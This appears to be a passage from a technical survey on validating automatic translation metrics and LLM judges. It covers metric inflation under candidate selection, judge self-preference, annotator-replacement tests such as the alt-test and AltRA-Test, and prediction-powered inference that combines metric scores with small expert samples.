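The metric is exactly right on average, since both columns have a mean of 80. C has the highest score but a quality of 76, so picking it raises the system's score by 4 points while lowering its quality by 4.

Selection usually does improve quality, though by less than the score suggests. If quality varies between candidates with variance $\sigma_q^2$, and the metric's errors are independent of quality with variance $\sigma_e^2$ (both normally distributed), the real share of the gain is

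$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

If quality and the metric's error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the highest-scoring of ten candidates raises the score by 10.9 points on average but quality by only 5.4. Choosing from 100 candidates raises them by 17.7 and 8.9. Half the gain in score comes from metric error in both cases, so the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Training a system to maximise the metric can increase the overestimate further, because training favours wording that the metric overrates.

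*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that the WMT organisers' automatic ranking may favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations. These include systems that use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar to the others, often as judged by a metric.

To measure the effect on the metrics, Lavie and colleagues then recomputed the metrics' system-level agreement with human ratings. They included only translation systems that were very unlikely to have used metrics in training, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

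| Evaluator | All systems | Untuned systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Results improved for the metrics that developers had probably tuned their systems to, and barely changed for the others. COMET-22 still trailed chrF, so tuning explains only part of the learned metrics' poor results that year. The control metric improved most, although developers have little reason to tune a system to a metric that ignores the source. The control starts from the same language model as COMET-22 and was also trained on WMT ratings, so wording that raises one score may raise the other. A second learned metric of the same kind is therefore a weak check on the first.

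The organisers advise against evaluating a system with any metric that played a role in its training. A gain that shrinks when the metric changes is a warning sign. Tencent's team wanted TransRubric partly to help develop its models. *Hy-MT3* also reports scores from GEMBA, an older LLM-judge method, run with a different underlying model. The table compares the team's previous 30-billion-parameter model with the new one on 33 widely used languages.

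| Translation directions | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| To and from Chinese | 90.4 → 94.1 | 90.4 → 90.7 |
| To and from English, without Chinese | 92.1 → 94.8 | 90.9 → 91.4 |
| All others | 88.3 → 92.1 | 88.5 → 89.1 |

TransRubric's gains are about six to eleven times as large as GEMBA's. Some of this difference could be inflation, but GEMBA may also be too coarse to separate strong systems, since it scores nearly all of them close to 90. On 64 less widely used languages, both scores rose by about 20 points or more, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of judge. Expert ratings of the two versions would show whether the gains on the 33 languages are inflated.

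### LLM judges that score their own output

A model that both translates and judges may overrate its own translations, since the same tendencies can shape both the wording and the score. *Hy-MT3* doesn't discuss this, but its scores allow a rough check. Its TransRubric scores are averaged from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen3.5 model, and the systems they score include DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself and a newer Qwen model. GEMBA instead uses an open model from OpenAI. The table shows the five systems with the highest TransRubric averages, all of which reasoned before translating.

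| Translation system | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.5 | 82.6 |

DeepSeek leads by two points when it is one of the judges and ranks fourth when it is not. This is consistent with self-preference, but the evidence is weak because the GEMBA scores are within a point of each other, the two methods use different instructions, and no human ratings show which ranking is right. Qwen3.8-Max ranks fifth under both methods, so there is no sign that it benefited from a judge in the same model family. GPT-6.1-Sol also does not rank first when OpenAI's own model is the judge.

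Length is another known weakness of LLM judges. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reported in 2023 that they could favour a longer answer even when the extra text added nothing. A team can easily test for this by padding some answers with repetition and checking whether their scores rise. It can also check whether a judge favours its own developer's models by rescoring the leading systems with a judge from a developer whose models are not in the comparison.

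## Testing whether a metric can replace annotators

To judge whether a metric can replace an annotator, its agreement with experts has to be compared with how well another annotator would agree with them. Even a metric with high agreement can fall short of that, and one with low agreement can exceed it if people rarely agree on the task. Two statistical tests, one from 2025 and one from 2026, compare a model directly with the people it would replace. Both were designed for LLM judges but can be adapted to other metrics.

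### Why a high correlation is not enough

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested six language models on ten datasets. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the annotators' majority answer 68% of the time but failed the test for replacing one of them. On a task sorting word associations into 16 types, it matched the majority only 38% of the time and just passed. Two annotators agreed 66% of the time on the first task and 33% on the second, so 38% was about as good as a person. MT-Bench also had only 120 items, which makes passing harder. No fixed pass mark for accuracy or correlation would have separated these cases correctly.

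Agreement can also be high because almost every item is easy. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to check BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence should be acceptable. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But people reject only 5.5% of the pairs, so a checker that approved everything would score 94.5%. The models found 9% to 20% of the pairs that people reject, while a single person found 47%.

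Correlation also ignores the size of differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), an LLM judge ranked pieces of code much as a human rater did (rank correlation 0.77), but its scores showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the human's. One rater and 20 pairs are too few to tell which was right, but a team that wants to know how much better a new system is should check whether the metric and human raters agree on the size of the improvement.

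Most validation studies also reduce several human ratings to one "correct" label, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that more than one rating may be valid.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

The Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, needs at least three people who have rated the same items. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items. The test has five steps:

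1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each text, measure how close the model's score is to the remaining annotators' scores, and how close the set-aside annotator's score is.
3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of texts on which the model is at least as close as the annotator, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model is at most slightly worse than the annotator.
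5. Repeat this for every annotator. The winning rate is the share of annotators for whom the model succeeds, after a correction for running several tests. A model passes with a winning rate of at least 0.5.

Suppose three translators score a translation 1, 2 and 2, and the model scores it 2. With the first translator set aside, the model matches the other two, while the first translator is a point away from both, so the model is closer. With the second translator set aside, the model and that translator tie because they gave the same score.

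Step 4 is a non-inferiority test, a method for showing that a substitute is not worse than the original by more than an agreed margin. The model succeeds against an annotator if the data show, with statistical confidence, that

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ can decide the result. If the model is closer on 25 of 100 texts, the annotator is closer on 30, and they tie on 45, then $\rho^f$ is 0.70 and $\rho^h$ is 0.75. The p-value is about 0.02 with a margin of 0.2 and about 0.25 with a margin of 0.1. If all three annotators produced these numbers, the model's winning rate would be 1 with the first margin and 0 with the second. A model can therefore "win" while being slightly worse than the annotator. Showing that a model is better requires a margin of zero.

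### What the margin assumes about cost

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They reason that replacing an expert saves more money and effort, which justifies a greater loss of quality. They also expect experts to be more reliable, and recommend smaller margins when agreement among annotators is low.

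A wide margin makes sense if the price of a rating is the main concern. However, teams often pay for experts because mistakes have serious consequences, as with medical advice, and a wide margin is then hard to defend. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that a researcher can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one possible justification.

Every model passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and failed on all but one dataset when it was below 0.05.

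A poor metric can also pass the test when most texts have the same score, as happened with *SummEval*. Calderon and colleagues used only its expert ratings, and with plain instructions no model passed on the four qualities combined. The small model Mistral 7B passed when judged on factual consistency alone, although its scores across all four qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The experts had given 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. A program that always answered 5 would also pass, because it would tie with the annotator on most texts. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts with rarer scores. They also found that two of the models passed overall when the prompt included four rated examples, which brought the models' use of the scale closer to the experts'.

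A metric such as COMET does not score on the annotators' scale, so the test can't use its scores directly. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that converts each annotator's and the model's scores into ranks. This version still compares scores on individual texts, so a metric that fails it may still rank whole systems well.

### AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires the same people to rate every item, which rarely happens in crowd projects. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected did not meet this requirement. Their test requires at least three human labels per item, but the annotators can differ from item to item.

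The computer draws a new sample of items with replacement, then picks three human labels for each item. It calculates the agreement between these labels, $R_h$, using Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates the agreement of the mixed panel, $R_m$. The researchers repeated this 300 times. A model passes if the following holds in at least 95% of the repetitions:

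$$R_m > R_h - c(1 - R_h)$$

Since $1 - R_h$ is the human disagreement, setting $c$ to 0.1 allows the model to increase disagreement by up to a tenth. For panels of $k$ labels, the margin is multiplied by $3/k$, because replacing one label out of ten has less effect than replacing one out of three.

Human agreement was 0.60 in the *SummEval* sample that Omar and colleagues used, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 and the mixed panel's agreement must stay above 0.56. Eight of the 11 judges failed, with averages between 0.28 and 0.54. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.65 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.61.

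The third Gemini model, 3.5 Flash-Lite, averaged 0.58, which is 0.02 above the limit but does not guarantee a pass. If that margin varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.015, its fifth percentile would be about −0.005, and the model would fail. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it would pass.

Across all the datasets, which include images, audio and video, model judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings when prompted to reason before answering. The number rose to 95 when each judge used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best.

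The second figure is probably too favorable, because a poor judge gets several chances to pass. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each time, five independent attempts would give it a 23% chance of passing at least once. The real chance is lower because all the attempts use the same items. A team can avoid the problem by choosing its prompt on one set of items and running the test on another.

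The results depended mostly on the task. Every judge passed when labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, and the best judge lowered it to 0.61. In 49 of the 71 passes, the judge increased agreement, so it agreed with the human panel more than a typical member did.

### How many items, and how much agreement

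In simulations with known correct answers, AltRA-Test accepted 88% with 100 items and 98% with 200 items of the models that were more accurate than the human annotators. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, the alt-test accepted fewer of the more accurate models.

On the real datasets, models that passed with 300 items needed about 115 on average. That average excludes models that failed with 300 items, so it is not very informative about borderline cases. One hundred items is a reasonable start, but a model may fail at that size only because there is too little data.

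Omar and colleagues also had independent correct labels for one dataset, of small photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works, though recognising a truck in a photograph is much more clear-cut than judging a translation.

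The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the margin grows as agreement falls. Only one of the three pairs of labels in a mixed panel consists of two human labels, so a model that labels at random reduces agreement to about a third of its original value.

| Human agreement | Lowest acceptable agreement | Agreement with a random model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
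| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the random model passes if there are enough items. In the simulations, random models began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The non-experts who judged endorsement in emotional-support replies had an estimated reliability of only 0.08, so passing against them would mean very little.

The alt-test lets a metric do worse than the annotators by a larger margin when they are experts, while AltRA-Test allows a smaller margin when annotators agree closely, as experts often do. On *SummEval*, the published alphas of 0.71 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowd would give AltRA-Test margins of about 0.03 and 0.05. The two tests use different units for their margins, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

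### Passing against a crowd and failing against experts

Both tests measure how well a model matches the annotators supplied, so a model that shares their bias has an advantage. The earlier model of rating error shows how large this advantage can be.

Suppose, as before, that true quality and the crowd's shared bias each have a variance of 1, and the crowd's noise has a variance of 4. The experts have no shared bias, and their noise has a variance of 1. One judge measures quality perfectly. A second judge, the imitator, shares the crowd's bias and has its own errors with a variance of 1. When there are many texts and the panel's members have the same average score, agreement is the average covariance between members divided by their average variance.

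| Panel of three | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| All human | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Lowest acceptable agreement | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Two people and the perfect judge | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Two people and the imitator | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The imitator passes the test with crowd ratings but not with expert ratings. A team with only crowd ratings would also prefer the imitator to the perfect judge, because the imitator raises agreement and the perfect judge slightly lowers it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

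The closest real example comes from their analysis of DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety. Four models passed against the whole pool of annotators. When the researchers ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed against the Latinx annotators. This result is suggestive at best, because running 13 tests gives a model more chances to fail and agreement in the whole pool was only 0.20. The groups also differed by demographics rather than level of training.

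Several existing datasets could support a direct comparison of experts and crowd workers:

- *SummEval* has enough raters in both groups. With its published agreement figures, a judge would have to keep panel agreement above 0.44 against the crowd and above 0.68 against the experts.
- The 2020 English–German translation data include three crowd and three professional SQM ratings per segment. With the individual ratings, a researcher could run AltRA-Test once against each group.
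- The emotional-support study had only two experts, too few for either test in its recommended form.

Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of the alt-test for teams with a single expert. It compares the model with each non-expert to see which is closer to the expert's scores, the comparison a team needs when choosing between a metric and a crowd. They do not demonstrate this version on their ten datasets, each of which has only one kind of annotator.

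They warn that a research team could make a model look good by comparing it with weak non-experts. The weakness matters less if the team would otherwise hire these workers, but the comparison should then use as many workers as the team normally would. If the team usually averages five ratings, that average should count as one annotator.

Passing these tests also does not show that a model can replace all the annotators, because both tests compare the model with one person at a time. In the BLiMP study, the best model was about as good as one person at finding the pairs that people reject, but not as good as a panel of three. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which tests language models as graders of student answers, replaces two human raters at once but always keeps at least one.

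A good overall result can also hide a consistent fault. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language models that graded answers to riddles agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8. But each model rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. Teams should therefore check results separately for the kinds of text that matter most to them.

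### When few items share raters

AltRA-Test allows annotators to label as few as one item each, and in simulations this hardly changed its results. It still requires three labels for every item it uses. WMT's 2020 ratings averaged less than one per segment, so neither test could have been run on them.

Researchers often measure human agreement on only a small subset of items. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human labels on 152 items, 30 of which had been labelled by two people. The two people's kappa on those 30 was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous items. But with only 30 items, the 95% confidence interval for the human kappa would run from about 0.07 to 0.72 if both labels were equally common, so the judge could be much better or much worse than a second person.

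The choice of shared items can affect measured reliability just as much. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), experts reached a reliability of 0.77 to 0.85 on counselling sessions that two of them had rated. On six calibration sessions, their alpha was only 0.24, although 94% of their paired scores were within a point of each other. These sessions were too alike in quality, which lowers alpha even when raters give similar scores.

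These are different statistics, but putting them into the AltRA-Test formula shows how much the passing threshold depends on human agreement. With human agreement of 0.24, a model would only need to keep the panel's agreement above 0.16. With 0.80, the threshold would rise to 0.78, so a judge that passed easily in the first case could fail badly in the second.

When experts are scarce, it is usually best to have three of them rate the same 100 randomly chosen texts. Splitting 300 texts between them takes the same number of ratings but doesn't measure their agreement. For cases with even less data, *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework called SparseAlign. The paper deals with old programming languages such as COBOL, which few experts still know, and warns that companies may end up using one unverified model to approve the work of another.

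### What to report

Whether a model passes depends on the annotators and the margin, so readers need to know about both to judge the result. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the annotators were, how they were trained, how well they agreed, and the reason for the choice of margin. They also ask for results for every model compared, not only the best one.

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer a broader checklist of 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the prototype, the final pipeline and the evaluation of the judge itself. Several questions address problems described above:

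- **Criteria:** What do they miss, and has anyone validated them for this task?
- **Test set:** Does it include difficult cases?
- **Tuning:** Which models and prompts did the team try, and what were the results?
- **Model:** Which version did the team use, when, and with what settings? If it is proprietary, is there an open alternative?
- **Results:** Are there separate figures as well as an overall average?
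- **Consequences:** What harm could a wrong evaluation cause?

The answer to the question about tuning would show how many prompts a team tried before one passed. The question about versions matters because a company can update a model after the test, and the earlier result may not apply to the new version. Chehbouni and colleagues also ask how the team plans to maintain or retire a judge that stays in use. The cards set no pass mark, so a team can complete all five for a judge that performs badly. They also include no specific question about how the people whose ratings serve as the standard were trained, and a team using either test should add one.

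## Combining metric scores with a small expert sample

A metric that fails the tests in the previous section can still make an estimate based on a small number of expert ratings more precise. A team scores every segment with the metric, has experts rate a random sample, and uses the sample to correct the metric's average error. The corrected average therefore reflects the experts' standards rather than the metric's.

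### The estimate

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this idea, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, to comparing two translation systems. Both systems translate the same $L + U$ segments. Experts score both translations of $L$ segments, and the metric scores both translations of all $L + U$. For segment $j$, $d_j$ is the expert score of system 1's translation minus that of system 2's, and $f_j$ is the same difference in metric scores.

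The simplest correction starts with the metric's average difference on the $U$ segments that experts did not rate. It then adds the average amount by which the experts' differences exceed the metric's on the $L$ segments they did rate. A weight $\lambda$ controls how much the metric counts:

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} f_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(d_j - \lambda f_j)$$

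Writing $\bar{d}_L$ for the experts' average difference and $\bar{f}_L$ and $\bar{f}_U$ for the metric's averages on the two sets of segments, this becomes

$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_L + \lambda(\bar{f}_U - \bar{f}_L)$$

So the estimate is the experts' average, adjusted for which segments happened to be sampled. If the metric favours system 1 less on the rated segments than on the others, the sample probably makes system 1 look worse than it is, and the estimate moves up.

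Because the sample is random, $\bar{f}_L$ and $\bar{f}_U$ have the same expected value, $\phi$. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

$$\delta + \lambda(\phi - \phi) = \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference in expert scores. This holds for any metric and any weight fixed in advance. The metric could favour the worse system by ten points, or use a different scale from the experts, and the estimate would still be right on average.

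The two expected values may no longer cancel if experts rate only the segments that look difficult, or if the metric was trained on the experts' ratings of these segments. The team also has to measure the metric's error separately for each pair of systems, since a metric may be biased towards one system and not another.

### Choosing the weight

Let $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ be the variances of the expert and metric differences, and $\sigma_{df}$ their covariance. The variance of the estimate is

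$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{L} - \frac{2\lambda\sigma_{df}}{L} + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{U}\right)$$

which is smallest when

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_{df}}{(1+L/U)\,\sigma_f^2}$$

With that weight, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the expert and metric differences. The part outside the brackets is the variance with expert ratings alone. A useless metric has a correlation of zero and gets a weight of zero, which leaves the experts' average unchanged. A metric that tends to prefer the worse translation gets a negative weight and helps as much as one with an equally strong positive correlation.

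Suppose experts rate 100 segments, the metric scores these and 900 more, and the correlation is 0.6. The variance falls to

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.36 = 0.676$$

of its expert-only value, so the 100 rated segments do the work of 100/0.676, or about 148.

To see the estimate itself, suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points for the experts and 15 for the metric. The best weight is then 0.72. If the experts favour system 1 by 3.5 points on average, and the metric favours it by 5 points on the rated segments and 6 on the rest, the estimate is

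$$3.5 + 0.72 \times (6 - 5) = 4.22$$

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 3.5 | −0.4 to 7.4 |
| Metric alone | 5.9 | 5.0 to 6.8 |
| Experts and metric | 4.2 | 1.0 to 7.4 |

If the true difference is 3 points, the metric's narrow interval misses it and the other two contain it.

### Tests on translation data

Gao and colleagues tested this on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. They treated the average difference in human scores over a whole dataset as the true difference between two systems. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 to 200 segments with human scores and 800 without, and checked whether a 95% confidence interval contained the true difference.

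Intervals from the LLM judge GEMBA alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. After correction with human scores, coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone. An interval can miss the true difference even when GEMBA ranks the better system higher, because the estimated size of the difference can be wrong.

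To compare metrics, Gao and colleagues introduce the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, the average of $\rho^2$ over all pairs of systems. When there are many more unrated segments than rated ones, this is roughly the share of human ratings that a metric saves. The table gives the ratio for the best metric on each dataset and for two metrics based on overlap with a reference.

| Dataset | Best metric | Its ratio | chrF | BLEU |
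|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | MetricX | 0.155 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 2022 English–Russian | MetricX | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 2022 Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 0.093 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 2023 English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 0.037 | 0.003 |
| 2023 Japanese–English | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| 2024 Czech–Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 0.124 | 0.079 | 0.043 |

The worked example was therefore optimistic in assuming a squared correlation of 0.36. With the best metrics here, 100 rated segments give an estimate as precise as about 110 to 123 would without a metric, and with BLEU the equivalent is at most 105. A 15% reduction would lower the 2021 study's estimate of 951 MQM ratings per system for English–German to about 800.

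The savings depend on how well a metric predicts expert scores on single segments, so a metric that ranks whole systems well can still save little. On the Japanese–English data, the metric XLsim came fourth of 35 on soft pairwise accuracy but 19th on the Saving Ratio.

Metrics predict the difference between two systems' human scores less well than they predict the scores of a single system. Across the six datasets, the average correlation between metric and human scores was 0.27 to 0.43 for single systems but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences. A likely reason is that a difficult source sentence lowers both systems' scores. Metric scores reflect this difficulty, but subtracting one system's score from the other's removes it.

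Rating both systems on the same segments is still better, because using different segments for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

### Limits on the savings

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had already used essentially the same correction in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), to estimate the average quality of a single system. They collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, and compared them with BLEU, ROUGE and similar metrics. They found that the correction reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no other unbiased method can guarantee a lower variance from the same metric and ratings.

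Their analysis shows that noisy raters limit the savings as much as poor metrics do. Let $\gamma$ be the variance of rater noise divided by the variance in quality between texts, and let $\rho_q$ be the metric's correlation with the average that unlimited raters would give. The correction multiplies the value of each rating by

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho_q^2+\gamma}$$

For overall ratings of summaries, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could only double the value of each rating. When Chaganty and colleagues had workers edit the summaries instead and measured how much the text changed, $\gamma$ fell to 0.36 and the limit rose to a factor of about 3.8. An edit cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, and it measures something slightly different.

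Rater noise also affects how a team should assign its experts. Testing whether a metric can replace annotators requires several experts to rate the same texts, but for estimating an average, it is better for each expert to rate different texts. With $\gamma = 1$, one rating on each of 300 texts gives half the variance of three ratings on each of 100.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a stricter limit for right-or-wrong scores. If the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5. The correction then helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels would, however many texts the judge scores.

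A judge's rate of agreement with experts can overstate how much it helps. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and also ten correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each expert label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge.

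In experiments on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

The proof assumes that experts label a random sample and that judging is about as hard as doing the task. Dorner and colleagues point out that larger gains are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The bound also doesn't apply directly to graded translation scores. For those scores, doubling the value of expert ratings would require a correlation of 0.71 between score differences, far above what the metrics in the table achieve.

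### Errors with small samples

In practice, a team has to estimate the weight from the same ratings that it uses for the comparison. This introduces a small bias, but Chaganty and colleagues show that it shrinks quickly as the sample grows. Confidence intervals and significance tests are affected more because they treat the estimated weight as exact.

Gao and colleagues simulated pairs of systems with no real difference, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of cases. With 20 rated segments, the standard test on the corrected estimate found one in up to 12.3% of cases. The same kind of test on human scores alone found one in at most 5.9% of cases.

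A permutation test kept the rate between 4.8% and 5.1% with 20 segments. It subtracts the metric's average difference, then randomly swaps the two systems' labels on each segment and recalculates the estimate, including the weight. Repeating the swaps many times shows how often chance alone produces a result as large as the real one. The test assumes the differences are distributed symmetrically, and it detects real differences slightly less often.

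A weak metric can make an estimate from a small expert sample less precise. If scores are roughly normally distributed, estimating the metric's weight increases the variance by about $1/L$ of its expert-only value. With 20 rated segments, a metric therefore helps only if its Saving Ratio is above about 0.05, which BLEU did not reach on any of the six datasets. With 100 segments, the threshold is about 0.01. Calculating the ratio from a small sample also inflates it by a similar amount, so 20 segments are too few for choosing a metric.

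### Why the sample has to come from experts

The correction makes the estimate match the average opinion of whoever rated the sample. If crowd workers rated it and share a bias that favours system 2 by 3 points, the estimate will be 3 points too low on average.

Correcting with crowd ratings can therefore make a good metric worse. Suppose system 1 is truly 3 points better than system 2, the metric estimates a difference of 4, and the crowd's average difference is 0. The corrected estimate will be close to 0, which is further from the experts' opinion than the uncorrected estimate was. Chaganty and colleagues collected their ratings on Mechanical Turk, so their savings apply to estimating what crowd workers think.

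Correcting a suspected bias without any trusted ratings is also risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove an LLM judge's preference for long texts from its scores for summaries of 20 *SummEval* articles, where longer summaries had higher human scores. The correction lowered the judge's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43, but it helped on LLMBar, where extra length was not a sign of quality.

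### Three ways to spend one budget

Suppose a team has $800 to compare two systems, with prices and error sizes chosen only for illustration. Each segment needs two ratings, one per system. At $0.40 per crowd rating and $4 per expert rating, the team can afford to have the crowd rate 1,000 segments or experts rate 100. If experts rate 100, running the metric on the other 900 costs almost nothing. Differences between the two systems' scores have a standard deviation of 30 points for the crowd and 20 for experts.

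The table gives the typical error, in points, in the estimated difference. This error combines random error with any bias the crowd shares. The last column assumes four times the budget and four times as many segments.

| Ratings | Error with $800 | Error with $3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd, no shared bias | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Crowd, shared bias of 1 point | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Crowd, shared bias of 2 points | 2.21 | 2.06 |
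| Experts alone | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Experts and a strong metric ($\rho^2 = 0.15$) | 1.86 | 0.93 |
| Experts and the metric in the worked example ($\rho^2 = 0.36$) | 1.64 | 0.82 |

At these prices, crowd ratings beat expert ratings combined with a strong metric if the crowd's shared bias is below 1.6 points on an $800 budget, or below 0.8 points on a $3,200 budget. A larger budget therefore favours the experts. A team that has only crowd ratings cannot tell whether the crowd's bias is below the threshold.

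The price difference matters just as much. In the 2021 translation study, simple ratings from crowd workers and professional translators cost about the same. If both cost $4 here, the crowd could rate only 100 segments, and its error would be 3 points even without any shared bias.

The team could also treat crowd ratings as the cheap scores and use expert ratings to correct them, which would remove the crowd's bias. But paying for crowd ratings leaves less money for expert ratings. Even with the best split of the budget, this would do better than using experts alone only if the correlation between crowd and expert score differences were above about 0.57. A metric with a much lower correlation is still worth using because it is nearly free.
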